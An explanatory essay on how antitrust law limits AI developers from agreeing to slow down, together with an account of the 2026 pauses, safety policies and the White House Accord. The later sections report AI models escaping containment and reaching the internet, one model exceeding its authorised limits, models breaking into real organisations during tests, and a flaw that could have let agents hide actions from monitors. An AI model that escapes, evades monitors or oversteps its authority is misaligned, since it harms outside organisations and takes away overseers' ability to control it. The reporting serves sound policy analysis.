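Anthropic and SpaceXAI have a contract for computing power, and two AI developers that distrust each other could likewise sign one to hold back. In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 64, 50, 35 and 16, suppose the contract requires any firm that races to pay the other 20. A firm that races while its rival holds back then gets 44 instead of 64, less than the 50 it would get by holding back too. A firm that holds back while its rival races gets 36 instead of 16, slightly more than the 35 it would get by racing too, since the payments cancel out if both race. Holding back is now the better choice whatever the rival does, so neither firm has to trust the other.

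However, a court would not enforce the contract if it broke competition law, and the signed document would be evidence against both firms.

### A slowdown as a cartel

In the United States, Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements in restraint of trade. Courts condemn a few kinds of agreement *per se*, meaning without asking whether the agreement did any good. These include agreements among competitors to fix prices, divide markets or restrict output. Courts judge most other agreements under the *rule of reason*, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

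Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, sees a considerable risk that a court would hold an agreement to pause AI development illegal per se, because the companies would be promising to do less research and supply fewer models. Courts make exceptions for industries that could not exist without common rules, such as college sports. But even the rule of reason offers limited help, because it considers effects on competition rather than safety in general. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected engineers' defence that they had banned competitive bidding because it would lead to dangerous structures.

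Much depends on how companies arrange the pause. In 2023 Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed that when one developer's model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, that developer and the others should all stop work on similar models until adequate precautions are in place. Felstead assesses four versions of this scheme:

| Version | What the developers promise | Risk under US law |
|---|---|---|
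| Voluntary pausing | Nothing; each decides alone, under public pressure | Little, because there is no agreement |
| Pausing agreement | To pause when any member's model fails | Considerable |
| Mutual auditor | Each promises a shared auditor to pause when told that any model has failed | Uncertain; objective tests might persuade a court to apply the rule of reason |
| Legal requirement | Nothing; a law tells them when to pause | None |

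On this analysis, OpenAI's pause in September and Anthropic's six-week delay carried little legal risk, because each company acted alone. Companies may also watch each other and slow down in response, since American courts do not treat parallel conduct by itself as an agreement. The law therefore leaves room for self-enforcing restraint, in which one developer stops training after seeing another stop, but makes it risky for them to agree on a date, a limit on computing power or a definition of safety research.

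A public promise can also become an agreement. OpenAI's charter commits the company to "stop competing with and start assisting" any careful project that comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does. Felstead thinks that a promise only to stop competing might count as a decision OpenAI made alone. But the other company would presumably have to consent to the assistance, and that consent could be the agreement needed for a lawsuit.

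Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements that restrict competition, including those that limit production, technical development or investment. A joint cap on AI training could involve all three. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust more thoroughly than the law required. The case concerned only a limit on technical development, without any price-fixing.

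Unlike the carmakers, whose agreement led to dirtier cars, AI developers would argue that theirs led to safer AI. Article 101 allows for that argument by exempting an agreement that promotes technical or economic progress and gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, as long as the restrictions are indispensable and substantial competition remains. But since 2004 companies have had to judge for themselves whether they qualify, and they can face a fine if they are wrong. Constantin (2026) remarks in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* that Amodei wants an American waiver but Europe "has nobody to ask". An American waiver would not bind the European Commission, and the American developers also sell their models in Europe.

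### What rivals may do together

Working together on safety research carries much less legal risk. Felstead thinks that testing each other's models, sharing incident reports or jointly building models for safety tests would be unlikely to raise serious concerns under American law. When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, they used only public ones. Testing unreleased models would uncover dangers earlier, but it could also reveal a rival's product plans, and regulators worry that sharing such plans makes it easier for companies to collude.

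The National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993 requires courts to judge joint research ventures and standards organisations under the rule of reason. Those that notify the government are also liable only for the actual harm, instead of the usual three times that amount. But the act does not cover agreements that restrict the marketing or distribution of a product. It could therefore protect developers who write a common test for dangerous capabilities, but probably not those who agree that nobody will release a model before March. Felstead suggests amending the act to allow temporary pauses in response to specific dangers.

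The EU has a similar exemption for joint research, but it covers competitors only if their combined market share is at most 25% and they do not agree to limit output. Together, the leading AI developers might well exceed that share. However, the EU's AI Act already requires companies to evaluate their most capable models and reduce the risks they find, which raises safety standards without any agreement between the companies.

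American companies have had less official guidance on collaborating with competitors since December 2024, when the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which both enforce antitrust law, withdrew guidelines that had been in place since 2000. A company can still ask the Department of Justice to review a plan in advance. The department may reply that it doesn't intend to sue, reply that it will sue, or decline to state its intention. Even a favourable reply gives limited protection, because the department can change its mind, and state governments and private parties can bring their own cases.

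An administrative waiver for AI developers might have the same weakness, so lasting protection would probably require a law. Under the Defense Production Act, the president can approve voluntary agreements among companies for national defence, and companies that carry them out may have a defence against antitrust claims. A 2015 law also exempts sharing information about cybersecurity threats from antitrust law. In 2026 Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff proposed a similar exemption for information about cyber and biological threats, loss of control over AI, and Chinese attempts to steal data. By mid-September their proposal was part of the annual defence bill, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*. It would help developers warn each other of danger but would not let them agree to slow down.

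### Whether developers need an exemption

Amodei wrote in September that the government would "need to issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) describes the waiver as permission for rivals to discuss joint limits on the pace of development.

Altman replied that companies should start developing and applying safety measures without waiting for an "anti-trust exemption or legislation", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Backs Federal AI Safety Framework As Capabilities Race Ahead*. OpenAI was already writing a *safety case*, a documented argument that the work is safe, before training runs that it expected to make its models much more capable. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the company had been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google for weeks and did not need a waiver. According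 to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, several antitrust experts agreed that existing law was enough and pointed to an official statement that companies may share information on cybersecurity.

Yet OpenAI had also asked members of Congress whether coordinating an industry-wide slowdown would be legal, according to a Wired report relayed in Asianet Newsable's *Why Is OpenAI Pushing To ‘Pace’ AI Development*. This is consistent with Altman's and Lehane's statements, which were about safety measures and discussions, not a joint limit on speed. The cybersecurity statement also covers sharing information. Altman is probably right that companies can start on safety without an exemption, but Amodei has good reason to want one before rivals negotiate a slowdown.

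FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for an antitrust exemption and new regulations at the same time. He argued that the regulations would keep out new competitors while the exemption would let existing ones cooperate. He was giving his personal opinion, but the FTC could bring a case against a slowdown agreement, so his remarks may have made the companies more anxious to get an exemption.

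The Times of Israel reported that Gomez also opposed the waiver and did not want a few leading laboratories to write the rules. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request for an exemption "a ruse" and say companies can hold safety talks without one.

These critics have a sound economic reason for their suspicion. Suppose four leading developers each spend 30 a year trying to overtake the others but remain about level. If they all agree to spend only 10, each saves 20 and keeps its market share, while customers wait longer for better models. The companies would want this agreement even if AI posed no danger, so their support for it does not prove that they fear a disaster.

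One reply to Ferguson's objection is that a slowdown by the leaders alone gives smaller competitors such as Cohere a chance to catch up. This is persuasive if the smaller companies remain free to develop at full speed. But the objection still applies if the leaders also obtain rules that newcomers cannot afford to follow.

Another reply is that customers and the public also benefit if a slowdown prevents a disaster, whereas an ordinary cartel gives them nothing in return for higher prices. That benefit depends on how large the danger is and how much the agreement reduces it, and the companies are poorly placed to judge either impartially. The argument is therefore stronger for a limit set by law than for one the companies negotiate under a waiver. A law would need no exemption and would partly answer Gomez's complaint about who writes the rules, though the leading companies would still lobby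 over its terms.

If Congress preferred an exemption, it could attach conditions. The Law Reform Institute has drafted a bill to exempt exchanges of information about the risks of frontier models. The bill would still let the Department of Justice and the FTC ask a court to stop anticompetitive conduct.

### Giving away part of the prize

Developers could also agree on what happens to the winner's profits without limiting each other's speed. Under a *windfall clause*, every developer promises to donate a large part of any extraordinary profits from AI to good causes. Bova and colleagues added this promise to the model in *Racing to the Precipice*, where the leader cuts safety just enough that overtaking it isn't worth the risk to rivals.

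In the earlier example from that model, the leader was 0.2 ahead and each team thought a rival's victory half as bad as a disaster, so the leader accepted a 60% chance of disaster. Now suppose that each firm values a donated dollar 60% as much as one it keeps. The formulas that Bova and colleagues derive give these results, where a safe victory without donations is worth 1:

| Share of the windfall pledged | Chance of disaster | Leader's expected payoff | Rival's expected payoff |
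|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 50% | 36% | 0.51 | 0.35 |
| 71% | 0% | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| 100% | 0% | 0.60 | 0.60 |

A firm gets the same benefit from the pledged donations whoever wins, so only the part of the windfall that the winner keeps is worth racing for. The leader does best if the pledge is just large enough to remove the danger, but even a pledge of the whole windfall leaves it better off than no pledge.

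Firms are more willing to sign when the race is more dangerous. With the same rivalry, but before anyone knows who is ahead, two firms would pledge everything if a donated dollar was worth at least 58 cents to them. For five firms, 33 cents would be enough. (Both figures assume a maximum capability of 2.)

In this design, the clause takes effect only once every competitor has signed, so no firm risks giving away its profits while its rivals keep theirs. But a single refusal stops the arrangement, and a leader far enough ahead to be fully safe anyway has nothing to gain by signing.

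The clause is weakest after somebody wins, because the winner would then lose a great deal of money by keeping its promise and may have enough power to obstruct the courts. Bova and colleagues argue that firms would rarely want to abandon the clause when they learn who is ahead. That is reassuring about the race itself, but by the end the winner has already had the benefit of the clause. If rivals expect the winner to break its promise, they have as much reason to race as before.

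Investors could also object, since the pledge would give away some of the future profits they are paying for. A developer that fears a rival's power more than its wealth would get little reassurance from the rival's donations.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, by David Tan, considers a different arrangement, in which the loser of the race gets part of the prize. Tan models two states, but the same calculation can apply to two firms. Suppose launching a powerful AI costs 20 and has a 20% chance of causing a disaster that costs each firm 100. Each firm's expected loss from the disaster is 20, whichever of them launches. A firm that expects its rival to launch therefore gains by launching first if the prize is above 25, since an 80% chance of winning it is then worth more than the launch cost. For the two firms together, a launch is worthwhile only if the prize is above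 75, because it must also cover their combined expected loss of 40.

If the winner had to give a third of the prize to the loser, neither firm would gain by launching first until the prize reached 75. If the possible disaster were larger, the loser's share would have to be closer to half. Tan also thinks sharing would make it safer for rivals to monitor each other. Monitoring can reduce the pressure to race while both firms are far from finishing. But a firm that learns its rival is about to launch may rush out an unsafe system unless it expects a share of the prize.

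A court might treat firms that share profits with each other as a cartel, so donating the money to good causes is probably legally safer. Developers could instead share knowledge. Gan proposes that they publish every capability finding immediately, which any developer could start doing without an agreement.

### Promises with a penalty

Another option is to penalise only companies that break a promise to be careful. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) tests this in a version of the race game with safe and unsafe moves. Before the race, two teams can promise to play safe, but the promise counts only if both make it. A team that then plays unsafe loses speed in later rounds. A team that refused to promise can play unsafe without a penalty.

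The freedom to refuse is meant to solve a problem that Han, Pereira and colleagues found in an earlier paper, *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (2020). Punishing all unsafe play could protect teams from a harmful race, but when the risk was low, it could also stop them from taking risks that would have benefited them on average. As in the original model, these averages leave out harm to the public.

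When promises are voluntary and the risk is low, most teams openly refuse to make one. At intermediate risks, the most successful teams promise to play safe, keep the promise with teams that also make it, and punish teams that break it. They play unsafe against teams that refuse to promise, so those teams can't take advantage of them.

The arrangement works well only if punishing a cheat does not slow the honest team much. Suppose the punishment slows the cheat from 1.5 to 0.5, where 1 is the speed of safe play. If punishing slows the honest team by 0.3, it still moves at 0.7, faster than the cheat. If punishing slows it by 1, the honest team stops completely while the cheat continues at 0.5, and teams that promise to be safe and then race begin to appear. When an outside institution imposes the penalty, the honest team loses no speed, and voluntary promises again lead to safer play.

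AI developers have few penalties this strong. Han, Pereira and colleagues suggest that companies could report misconduct to the authorities and the media, or refuse to share knowledge with the offender. Reporting is easy, but bad publicity is unlikely to slow a company by two-thirds. Cutting off its computing power might, and some developers supply computing power to rivals, as Google and SpaceXAI do to Anthropic. But developers that jointly cut off a competitor could face an antitrust case over the boycott.

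The model also assumes that teams can see every breach. Han, Lenaerts and colleagues think ordinary contracts could enforce the promises. That is plausible for a promise to test AI models in a certain way, but much less plausible for a promise to slow down, because the contract might be illegal.

### Making a developer pay for the danger

Tan proposes making a developer liable for its rivals' losses as well as its own by requiring it to set aside money before launching a system, either in an account controlled by someone else or through a catastrophe bond. The developer would lose the money if it launched without an independent safety certificate, even if nothing went wrong, so nobody would have to collect damages after a disaster.

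In the example where each firm launches once the prize is above 25, suppose a firm must pay 100 if its AI proves unsafe. It then launches first only if the prize is above 50. A payment of 200, twice what a disaster costs each firm, raises the threshold to 75, the level that is best for the two firms together.

Tan calculates the payment as if it were due only when the AI proved unsafe, which has a 20% chance here. But under the proposal, a developer that launches without a certificate is certain to lose its deposit. A deposit of 40 would therefore deter an uncertified launch as much as a 20% chance of paying 200. Tying the deposit to the certificate makes the proposal more affordable, but it also means a careless certifier could remove the deterrent entirely.

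A developer that believes it is safer than its rivals is harder to deter. Suppose each firm thinks its own AI has a 20% chance of causing a disaster and its rival's has a 30% chance. Each would expect its own launch to prevent a more dangerous one, so without liability it would launch once the prize was above 12.5 instead of 25. Raising the threshold to 75 would take a payment of 250 instead of 200. Laboratory heads often describe their rivals as careless, so this problem is probably common.

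Tan accepts that no company could afford a large enough deposit for a global disaster, but notes that a smaller one would still discourage some dangerous launches. He expects liability to work best for severe disasters that society could survive. A developer that expected to dominate the world after winning might consider the deposit a small loss by comparison.

The deposit would also not cover a model that a company uses only internally. A requirement that began at launch would have come too late to prevent the attack on Hugging Face. A deposit for training or internal use would cover more of the danger, but a company that adopted one alone would tie up money while its rivals could spend theirs on chips.

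## When developers loosened their pledges and when they held back

The worry about acting alone also shaped developers' own safety policies. Anthropic and OpenAI each made some of its promises depend on how rivals behave. Yet in the second half of 2026, both companies stopped some of their work without any assurance that others would do the same.

### Anthropic withdraws a promise to pause

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, defined capability levels and the safeguards each required. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level.

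The third version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026 and dropped that commitment. It separates what the company expects to do regardless of its rivals, such as publishing a report on its models' risks every three to six months, from what the company thinks the whole industry should do to keep catastrophic risk low. Anthropic wrote that it "cannot commit to following" the recommendations for the industry "unilaterally".

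Anthropic described the change as a response to a "collective action problem". It argued that if one careful developer paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

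Anthropic conceded in the policy that this situation had "not yet arisen", which means it loosened its promise because of what it expected rivals to do. Two firms in an assurance game can likewise end up racing merely because each suspects that the other is bold.

An appendix contains three promises that depend on competitors:

- If Anthropic has clear evidence that no rival will soon have a comparable model, it will delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, but only while it believes it has a significant lead.
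- If it has strong evidence that every rival with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good.
- If a rival adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to do so, but will not necessarily delay.

The first two promises apply to "highly capable" models, which Anthropic roughly defined as those that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one. In November it told investors that it had met a threshold of this kind, so these promises may already apply. Anthropic had revised the policy four more times by 8 July but kept the appendix.

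The first promise applies only if the company has a clear lead. A company in an assurance game would offer the second, since it will hold back if the others do. But the second promise applies only if the company has strong evidence about every relevant competitor, and if all of them adopted the same rule, each could wait for the others to go first. In 2026 several developers were a few months apart and could not check one another's safeguards, so neither promise would have required a delay.

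In Gan's model, a developer that slows down alone loses out but still makes the world safer, which counts against Anthropic's argument. However, the model assumes that all developers are equally careful. If the one that paused were much more careful than the others, and its research or example made their models safer, its absence from the frontier could do harm, but Anthropic is not an impartial judge of how careful it is.

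*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an insider's personal defence of the new policy on the Effective Altruism Forum, predicted that the move away from "hard commitments" would upset some people. The author replied that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had warned that it might do so if other developers made no similar commitments.

This makes the change less of a betrayal, but also means the original pledge was weaker than it looked. A promise that a company can withdraw restrains it only if withdrawing it would hurt the company. Anthropic received some bad press, but its revenue kept growing and investors paid more than the announced range for its shares nine months later, so the harm seems to have been small.

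Fear of rivals was probably a real reason for the change. If Anthropic had only wanted to be free of restrictions, it would have had little reason to promise delays if its rivals were also careful. But the company may also have doubted that it could meet its own standard. It wrote that it could not "unilaterally make guarantees" about the safety of AI that can automate research. A pledge to pause until it could give such guarantees might have stopped its work for years, whatever its rivals did.

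### OpenAI's clause about careless rivals

OpenAI had made its promises conditional ten months earlier, in April 2025. Its *Preparedness Framework* requires adequate safeguards before release for a model with "High" capability in a dangerous field such as cyberattacks, and also during development for a "Critical" one. If another developer releases such a system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI "could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards" that it requires.

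OpenAI argues that a careless rival raises the danger to the world whatever OpenAI does, so OpenAI's own safeguards then prevent less harm. Before relaxing its requirements, OpenAI would have to confirm rigorously that a rival had raised the danger in this way. It could then relax them only if doing so did not meaningfully increase the overall risk, it acknowledged the change publicly, and its safeguards remained more protective than the rival's. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause allowing this drew criticism when it appeared.

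The last condition prevents OpenAI from making its safeguards weaker than the careless developer's, but it allows them to come close. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards block 95 of every 100 attempts at misuse and the careless developer's block only 50. OpenAI could drop to 55 and still meet the condition, and other developers with the same clause could then lower their safeguards too.

The condition about overall risk is stricter, but OpenAI decides for itself what counts as a meaningful increase. Suppose the rival's model creates a 10% chance of a severe attack each year. Four other developers could each save money by relaxing their safeguards, and each would add one percentage point to that risk. Each might consider one point too small to matter, but together they would raise the risk to about 14%.

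Anthropic promised to be stricter if its rivals are careful. OpenAI instead allowed itself to relax its safeguards if a rival is careless, though its version has the advantage that it can't do so on suspicion alone. OpenAI does not appear to have used this clause, and when it found in August 2026 that one of its models might be Critical, it tightened its safeguards.

### What OpenAI stopped

OpenAI stopped several kinds of work in 2026. Most of it involved *reinforcement learning*, a stage of training in which a model tries tasks and receives rewards for doing well.

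| Month | What OpenAI stopped | For how long | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| July | Running frontier models in research clusters where they could execute code or reach the internet | Some work resumed fairly quickly, the rest case by case | The attack on Hugging Face |
| August | Reinforcement learning on its latest models for release | Two weeks | The attack, and tests of an upcoming model, Astra |
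| August | Its largest planned run of reinforcement learning | Until 28 August | The same |
| September | Reinforcement learning and internal use of frontier models | 11 days, until 1 October | A research model reached the internet |
| September | The planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI still cited it as held back on 18 November | Internal safety tests |

The August measures had two causes. OpenAI said that Astra took no part in the attack on Hugging Face, but on 7 August it said it could not rule out that the model had Critical cyber capabilities. *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (Axios, 2026) reported that the company then slowed Astra's development, as its framework required. *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (Axios, 2026) reported that this may have been the first time a frontier developer publicly slowed a model because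 of such concerns.

Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that OpenAI continued smaller training runs, other research and customer products while its largest run was paused. OpenAI restarted that run on 28 August but still held back some smaller experimental ones, according to its *Path to Astra*.

In September a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. During the pause that followed, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents found ways to escape, move between systems and reach the live internet, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses before it resumed training.

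OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because, in internal tests, the model did not reliably stay within what it was authorised to do, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Reuters relayed in September. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) cited the model as an example of pacing. However, the company had released GPT-6.2 by the end of November, so withholding one model did not stop it from selling a later one.

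The two training pauses together lasted 25 days, more than a quarter of a three-month lead. They probably set OpenAI back by less than that, since each covered only part of its work. Experts told Fortune that investigating the attack had used computing power worth $4 million to $15 million. Even the higher figure is only about three hours of sales at OpenAI's August run rate, so the lost research time probably hurt the company more.

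The changes OpenAI kept afterwards may slow it more than the pauses did. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the models being monitored. It also began to require stronger evidence of safe behaviour throughout training, and a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. These measures divert resources from speeding up the development of every later generation of models.

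Outsiders have a harder time judging how well the repairs worked. In a pilot review earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have let AI agents hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that OpenAI had told the reviewers it had patched the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but that they had not verified the repairs.

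### Why OpenAI stopped

The incidents are the most obvious explanation, since the July and September pauses followed directly from failures to contain AI agents. The framework also mattered in August, because it required safeguards during the development of a Critical model. But OpenAI had written that it expected to update the rules before any model reached that level, and it was still planning the update on 18 August, when it suspected that Astra had reached it. The rule gave OpenAI a reason to slow down, but the company had to decide for itself what would be enough to resume.

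OpenAI also faced much of this danger itself. An agent that escapes from a test harms outsiders, but it can also damage the company's own systems and expose it to lawsuits, since it is clear which company is responsible. In Gan's model, by contrast, a developer's two rivals bear two-thirds of the harm that its haste does to the industry. A company can therefore have good reason to stop when an agent in its own data centre is dangerous, but little reason to slow down to prevent a disaster that would strike everyone.

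Legal and political pressure may have contributed. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces laws against unfair or deceptive practices, opened an investigation into several leading AI companies. OpenAI introduced its first restrictions immediately after the attack, so an investigation was probably not the only reason, although companies sometimes act early to prevent one.

Altman said that getting safety right was "more important than any company's momentum", Forkast reported. Others suspected commercial motives. Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* concluded that companies racing to sell products rarely hold back, unlike the scientists who met at Asilomar in 1975 to agree on precautions for genetic research. Boeing, for example, hid limitations of its 737 Max under pressure to catch up with Airbus.

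OpenAI held back, if only for weeks, but the pause is weak evidence of its leaders' motives. Suppose an observer thinks the leaders are equally likely to be willing to make large sacrifices for safety or to want only to avoid lawsuits and bad press. If the first kind of leader would pause after such an attack 90% of the time and the second kind 80% of the time, the pause should raise the observer's belief that they are the first kind from 50% to only 53%. Shelving a product can be stronger evidence, because the company gives up sales. But OpenAI's failures were already in the news when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, and releasing a model that ignored its limits could also have hurt its business.

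Fear of rivals did not prevent these pauses, but it may have kept them short. OpenAI resumed training once it was satisfied with its repairs, so nobody knows whether it would have waited six months if the repairs had taken that long.

### Whether rivals slowed too

Anthropic did not follow OpenAI's example at first. On 14 August it said it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its risk report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Axios saw this as a reversal of roles, since Anthropic had presented itself as the more cautious company.

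However, Anthropic disclosed in a 31 August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, that it had halted external evaluations of its models' hacking skills and paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. These steps were narrower than pausing whole models, so they were consistent with its earlier statement.

A month before that post, Anthropic had revealed that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests. The most likely trigger was therefore its own accidents, not OpenAI's pause. Two companies that respond separately to similar failures can appear to be cooperating, especially if they respond in the same month.

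There is little sign that OpenAI's restraint slowed Anthropic overall. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving 1.9 times as fast in October as a year earlier. This does not rule out a small slowdown in response, because nobody knows how fast Anthropic's models would have improved if OpenAI had not paused.

Anthropic's six-week delay before its next pretraining run is a better example of restraint, because it applied to the development of a new model. The company's February policy required the delay only if the company believed it had a significant lead. A developer can therefore show more restraint than it has promised in writing, but rivals can rely only on the promise in advance, because they don't see the conduct until afterwards.

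### An accord with auditors and no speed limit

On 29 September President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a single page of voluntary commitments. Mondaq's *Trump’s AI Accord* describes four layers of controls:

1. Each company monitors its models during training and use, including for signs that they could hack systems in unintended ways.
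2. An internal team checks that the monitoring works.
3. An outside auditor or evaluator checks it independently.
4. A committee of independent directors reviews the auditors' findings and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards. Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but it contains no penalties and assigns no federal agency to supervise it. It also does not specify what an auditor must test. Avani Desai, who heads a company that sells such audits, asked in a Fortune article, *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026), who would check the auditors. Her company could gain from stricter requirements for auditors, but the question is fair when a developer chooses and pays its own auditor.

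Several things probably explain why the Accord sets no limit on speed. Trump had rejected calls for a slowdown because he feared losing ground to China, and his administration preferred what he called "tremendous self-policing" to broad federal legislation, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). A common limit would have raised the antitrust problem that made Amodei ask for a waiver. Nvidia also sells the chips that developers use to go faster.

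Audits are also much easier for rivals to accept, because each company can hire an auditor without falling behind the others. Anthropic and OpenAI had already promised to admit outside evaluators when Amodei's rivals endorsed pacing earlier that month. The Accord therefore added little to what they would have done alone.

Audits can slow a company down if it has to stop when it fails one. In the AI Futures Project's illustrative example, on which Gan based his calculations, outside assessors estimate the risk each company poses and the government caps that risk. The chance of disaster then falls from 75% to about 40%, because a company that reaches the cap must wait until it can make its models safer. The Accord provides for outside assessors but does not cap risk. It requires companies to fix the problems that auditors find, but does not require them to stop training in the meantime.

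On 3 December the signatories set dates for some of these steps. Besides the deadlines for hiring an auditor and adopting minimum internal standards, they agreed to form their internal teams by the end of the month and will "aim to" have their board committees meet by 31 January 2027, according to a Reuters story in the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard. These dates make it easier to check whether the companies keep their promises, but none limits how fast a company may develop AI.

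The government might still be able to enforce the Accord indirectly. If a company falsely claimed in public to have an independent audit, the Federal Trade Commission could try to treat the claim as deceptive. Trump's new Super Intelligence Force, on which the commission's chairman is a vice chair, is also considering how existing liability laws could apply to AI companies. It should report in early February 2027, 120 days after Trump announced it, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Liability could make developers more careful, but the Accord does not prohibit signatories from training their next models faster.
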